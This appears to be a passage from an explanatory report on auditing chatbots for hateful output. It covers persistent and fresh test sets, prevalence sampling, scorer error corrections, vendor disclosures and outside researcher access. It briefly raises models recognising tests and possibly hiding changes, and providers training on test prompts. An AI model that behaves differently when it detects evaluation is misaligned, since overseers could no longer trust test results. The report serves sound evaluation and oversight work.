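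Testers can make the prompts harder to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, so that a provider cannot identify and reroute them. This is harder with hate speech, because an account that sends hundreds of hateful requests a day is likely to stand out. The model may also recognise the test. Two LLM judges rated how much Kaplan's questions looked like a test, and the average was 6 out of 7. The questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, but the study did not examine models that deliberately hide a change.

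Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. The persistent set shows whether the product now answers the same prompts differently, and the fresh set shows how it handles language and attacks that the old prompts lack. Together they help to narrow down the cause of a change:

| Failures on stable prompts | Failures on fresh prompts | Likely explanation |
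|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise | The product has become worse |
| No change | Rise | The product handles new language badly, or the fresh prompts are harder |
| Fall | No change | The provider may have trained on the stable prompts |
| Fall | Fall | The product has become safer, or the fresh prompts are easier |

The tester can run the fresh prompts on an earlier pinned version to check whether a worse result comes from a change in the product or from harder prompts. If no earlier version is available, the tester can use each fresh set for two periods, as labour surveys keep some households from one survey to the next. In March, for example, the tester would use the stable set, the fresh prompts from February and a new group of prompts. The February prompts serve as anchor items for comparing the two months, and the tester retires them after March, before the provider has seen them many times.

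The fresh set can be fairly small if its prompts are hard. With a failure rate near 1%, 100 prompts will usually produce at most two failures, which is too few to show a trend. If current models fail on 20% of 100 hard prompts, a rise to 35% is about 2.4 standard errors. That is slightly stronger evidence of change than a rise from 1% to 3% on 500 easier prompts.

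## Measuring harm in real traffic

Repeated probing shows how a chatbot answers prompts chosen by a tester, but not how often it gives hateful answers in real use. A company can measure that directly by scoring a random sample of real conversations and calculating the prevalence, the share of conversations or answers that contain a given harm. Drawing fresh samples also keeps the measurement current, since users keep supplying new slang and jailbreaks.

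The prevalence of hateful answers depends on the users as well as the model. Suppose that in January, 100 of every 100,000 messages to a chatbot ask for hateful content and the chatbot complies with 5% of them, giving 5 hateful answers per 100,000 messages. By June, many users have learned that it usually refuses and have stopped asking, so only 20 in 100,000 messages are hateful requests, but an update has raised the compliance rate to 15%. The prevalence has fallen to 3 per 100,000, although the model is now three times as likely to comply. A fixed test could detect the higher compliance rate but not the drop in prevalence, so a company needs to run fixed tests and also measure prevalence in real traffic.

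### What social media platforms publish

Social media companies have published prevalence figures for years. Facebook published its first for hate speech in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020), which estimated that 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views of content included hate speech. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) identified only three platforms that published such figures: Facebook, YouTube and Snap. It also explains that the number of removed posts is no substitute, because removals can rise when there is more hate speech, when moderators catch more of it, or when the policy changes.

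Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) describes the company's method for estimating how often users see content that violates its policies. Meta samples views instead of posts because one post may get a million views and another none. People then label the sampled posts under those policies. Two people label some of the posts, and a third settles any disagreement. For some violations, Meta samples more heavily where they are more likely, such as in groups. It publishes a 95% range, or only an upper limit if a violation is very rare. The estimates leave out private messages, which are the closest equivalent to a conversation with a chatbot.

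The latest figure for hate speech comes from Meta's global director of core policy, who told an Australian royal commission on antisemitism that it makes up roughly 0.02% of content, according to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta* (2026). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes prevalence as stable in the first half of 2026, naming only nudity and violent content as exceptions.

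This is about a fifth of the 2020 figure, but the two are not directly comparable because Meta loosened its rules on topics such as immigration and gender in January 2025, and posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations. The labelling can also change while the rules stay the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, to changes in how the company trains reviewers and organises their work. Meta also announced in the report that it would start using AI tools to measure prevalence, which would change the labelling again.

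Critics doubt Meta's figure for the prevalence of hate speech because the company now removes far less of it. Facebook removed about 5.8 million items of hate speech in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at antisemitism royal commission*. Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* argues that prevalence could have stayed stable after such a fall only if users would never have seen the removed posts anyway, or if the metric misses much of the hate speech.

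A rough calculation shows that reported prevalence could stay the same even if Facebook left up millions more hateful posts. The institute estimates that each Australian Facebook user sees about 5.8 hateful posts a year. At that rate, three billion users would account for about 4.3 billion views a quarter. If the 4.6 million posts that Facebook no longer removed each quarter had 100 views each, they would add about 11% to that total, raising prevalence from 0.020% to 0.022%, which still rounds to 0.02%. With 1,000 views each, prevalence would roughly double. The institute's other objection is stronger. A prevalence of 0.02% sounds tiny, but it represents billions of views.

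Outside measurements have not settled how prevalent harmful content is on Meta's platforms, and only Meta has the records of who saw what. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covers a report that Meta disputed, saying its own data showed stable prevalence throughout 2025.

### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

Human labelling becomes expensive when a harm is so rare that a company has to check hundreds of thousands of answers to find a few dozen cases. An automatic scorer can check that many, but its false alarms may outnumber the real cases.

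Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a chatbot's outputs is hateful. The scorer has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of hateful outputs, and a specificity of 99.9%, meaning that it correctly passes 99.9% of harmless ones. For a million outputs, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

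Only 90 of the 1,090 flagged outputs, about 8%, are hateful. Counting every flagged output as hateful gives a prevalence of 0.109%, nearly eleven times the true figure of 0.01%.

If the tester knows the scorer's error rates, a standard formula can correct the result. Let *p* be the true prevalence, *q* the share of outputs that the scorer flags, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The flagged share consists of correct flags and false alarms:

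*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this estimator to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. In the example, it gives (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1)/0.899, or about 0.0001, which is correct.

The correction works only if the tester knows the specificity almost exactly. If the tester assumes 99.91% instead of 99.90%, the estimate rises from 1.0 to 2.1 per 10,000. At an assumed 99.95%, the estimate is 6.6 per 10,000, and at 99.85% it is negative. An error in sensitivity matters much less: assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only to 1.1 per 10,000.

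Measuring specificity this precisely is hardly practical. People would have to label about 380,000 harmless outputs to estimate a false alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, and the margin of error would still be as large as the prevalence of harmful content.

The formula also fails if the scorer flags nothing, because *q* is then zero and the corrected prevalence is zero or negative, whatever the scorer's error rates. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges that check AI agents handling transactions, describes a batch in which the judge raised no flags but people confirmed 23 defects.

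### Sampling where harm is likely

A better remedy is stratified sampling with human review. The tester divides the traffic into groups (strata) by how likely they are to contain harm, and people label a random sample from each. The share of harmful outputs in each group then counts in proportion to the group's size:

prevalence = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + …

Here *W* is a group's share of all traffic and *p* with a number is the prevalence within that group.

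In the example, people could read all 1,090 flagged outputs and find the 90 hateful ones. False alarms would take time to read but would not distort the estimate. People would also read 10,000 of the 998,910 unflagged outputs, which contain only ten hateful ones. Nine times out of ten they would find none, and the estimate would be 90 per million, close to the true 100. But by the rule of three, the unflagged outputs could still include as many as 300 hateful ones. If the readers found one, it would count as about 100, and the estimate would rise to about 190.

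The method therefore gives a firm minimum but a much looser maximum. It is still far more informative than reading the same number of outputs at random, which would turn up about one hateful output. To tighten the maximum, the tester can add a group of outputs flagged by a different scorer or a list of new slang terms. Poorly chosen groups make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as people sample every group.

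Removing false alarms by hand makes changes in prevalence easier to detect, as it does with repeated probing. With a million outputs scored each week, if prevalence doubles, the number of flags rises by 1.9 standard errors and the number of confirmed cases by 5.5.

The image-sharing platform Pinterest runs a similar system every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it favours posts that have many views and a high risk score from existing safety models. A small constant added to each score gives low-risk posts a chance of selection too. The estimate then compensates for the uneven sampling:

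prevalence = Σ(*CY*/*d*) / Σ(*C*/*d*)

For each post in the sample, *C* is the number of views, *Y* is 1 if the post breaks the policy and 0 otherwise, and *d* is the probability of selecting the post in each draw. Dividing by *d* gives more weight to posts that the system was unlikely to pick. A company could adapt this method to a chatbot by counting each private answer as one view.

Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample, which made labelling about 15 times faster and more than ten times cheaper than human review alone. It checks the model's labels against experts' labels and majority votes among three human labellers. False alarms matter most when violations are rare, so Dobi and colleagues write the model's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once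 the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's disagreement with people could be mistaken for a trend. After an alert, the model labels the same sample again, and experts check the posts that contribute most to the rise in measured prevalence.

The prevalence of harmful content at Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so reports are a poor substitute for sampling. The problem is worse for chatbots, since a user who asked for a hateful joke is unlikely to report it. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders cannot use them as a standard for other companies.

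### What chatbot developers publish

The clearest published comparison between a fixed test and real traffic concerns sycophancy, or flattery, rather than hate speech. In OpenAI's test on a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. In early A/B tests, which give some users the new model while others keep the old one, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users. OpenAI based these preliminary results on a random sample of the models' answers.

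The agreement between the two tests is encouraging, and an A/B test avoids the problem of users changing their requests over time. But the fixed test scored the level of sycophancy, while the online test measured how often it occurred, so the percentages need not match. OpenAI published only the relative reductions, not the prevalence. It had also trained the new model to avoid sycophancy using conversations that resembled real traffic, which should improve both results.

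A similar match is less certain for hate speech. Hateful requests are rare, and the people who make them may change their wording when the model refuses. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.05% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs contain harassment, but this is only an upper bound for one model, not a series of figures that others can follow.

Anthropic has released one direct figure on antisemitism, in evidence that Theo Hourmouzis, who runs the company in Australia and New Zealand, gave to the royal commission in July 2026. The Australian Jewish News' *Investigations into digital platforms begin* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 produced no harmful content in nearly 200 multi-turn tests on antisemitism before release. Anthropic later examined 50,000 randomly selected Claude conversations from two weeks in June and found antisemitic content in five, or 0.01%. Users introduced it in all five, and Claude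 rejected or redirected the request in four.

If Claude's answer in the fifth conversation was harmful, the rate was 1 in 50,000, with a 95% interval from less than 1 to about 110 per million. That would also be one failure in five antisemitic requests, but five requests are far too few to estimate a failure rate. By the rule of three, the test that found no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, five requests would produce at least one failure about 7% of the time. A failure in the live sample would therefore be unlikely but would not contradict the test, especially as the sample may have included other Claude models.

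The figure also depends on how Anthropic scored the conversations, which the news report does not explain. A scorer with 99.9% specificity would have wrongly flagged about 50 conversations in the sample. To end up with only five cases, Anthropic must have used a more specific scorer or had someone check the flags. Neither would recover the cases the scorer missed. Hourmouzis conceded that Anthropic had not systematically tracked antisemitism over time, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

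Counts of banned accounts are easier to find but much harder to interpret. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it listed for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The increase could come from more abuse, more users or better detection, and the totals cover every kind of violation. Bans also change the traffic, because some of the people most likely to send harmful requests have to leave or open new accounts.

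### Public collections of conversations

Outside researchers usually rely on public collections such as WildChat to read real conversations. They can check every label, try different scorers on the same text, and find realistic prompts for new tests. These collections are less suited to calculating the prevalence of hate speech in a product like ChatGPT.

When the measured prevalence of harm is low, a scorer's false positives can account for much of it. Yu and colleagues used WildChat's figure of 0.14% for hate and toxicity to weight benchmark results. If the scorer behind that figure detected 90% of hateful or toxic content and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, the corrected prevalence would be about 0.04%. If it wrongly flagged 0.14%, false positives alone could explain the entire figure.

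The people in a collection also differ from a company's customers. WildChat's free, anonymous access may have drawn more toxic requests, but volunteers who knew that others might read their conversations could have held back. Nobody can tell from the collection alone which effect was larger. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) gives evidence that ordinary use differs. Outside researchers developed questions about user behaviour on WildChat, which contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's traffic. Some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories when Anthropic applied them to Claude.

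A newer project, the AI Observatory, brings together real AI conversations on a public platform. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes one of its leaders, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, on companies' reports about their own products: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Larger collections allow more detailed research and make rare harms easier to find, but they are still not a random sample of any one company's traffic.

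### Harm outside the sample

Some harmful output never enters any company's logs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safety training and run it on a private computer. The developer sees neither the requests nor the answers, so nobody can calculate how often the answers are harmful. Investigators can look for harmful output on social media, as CyberWell did with AI-generated antisemitic posts, but they often cannot tell which model generated a post, and they miss whatever people keep private.

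A fall in the prevalence of harmful content at one company may not mean that less is being generated overall. If a chatbot starts to refuse hateful requests more often, some users will give up and others may move to an open-weight model. The company's figure improves in both cases, but the total amount of hateful text falls only when users give up. Fixed tests are more useful here because a tester can run the same prompts on any model that people can download.

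Harm may also come from a small number of users. Suppose 1,000 of a service's ten million monthly conversations contain hateful answers, and 20 accounts are responsible for half of those 1,000. If those accounts leave, the prevalence falls by half even though the model hasn't changed. An average across all conversations doesn't show how easily a determined user can get hateful text. Companies could publish both the share of conversations that contained hateful answers and the share of accounts that received them, and show how much the busiest accounts contributed.

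### Access for outsiders

Proposals for outside access differ mainly in who sees the conversations. The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors and vetted researchers access to company data. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, three research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage, but nobody outside the company saw any conversations.

Each group submitted questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The groups received only categories, short descriptions and counts. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the researchers could publish unfavourable findings. Anthropic could review the work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude. It withheld or edited categories covering about 3–4% of the conversations in each study, mostly because they described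 how users got round safeguards. Those details would be useful to someone studying hateful output, but publishing them could help people produce it.

Privacy is the most serious objection to wider access. People discuss their health, religion and relationships with chatbots, and removing their names may not hide who they are. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's results, and the team could not identify anyone. However, the protection had drawbacks. Anthropic found the pilot slow and resource-intensive, and the pilot left out business and API customers. Anthropic also chose partners it already knew and trusted, which is reasonable for a trial but would be a weakness in a permanent system of oversight.

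The privacy rules also make rare harms harder to measure. If 1 in 10,000 conversations contained a hateful answer, a study of 250,000 would include about 25. Anthropic drops categories with too few conversations or users, and it plans to raise the minimum substantially, so a category this small could disappear from the results. If it did appear, a scorer with the error rates in the earlier example would flag about 250 harmless conversations along with 22 or 23 hateful ones. Somebody would have to read the conversations to separate them, which the system is designed to prevent. Anthropic also warns that Claude's descriptions can overstate harm, especially when a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation.

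As a compromise, the company could let a few vetted reviewers read flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest on its premises, and publish only the counts and the scorer's error rates. This would allow the stratified estimate described above without releasing any text. Users might still object to strangers reading their conversations. The company could include only users who consent, but those who ask for hateful material may be the least likely to consent, which would make the estimate too low.
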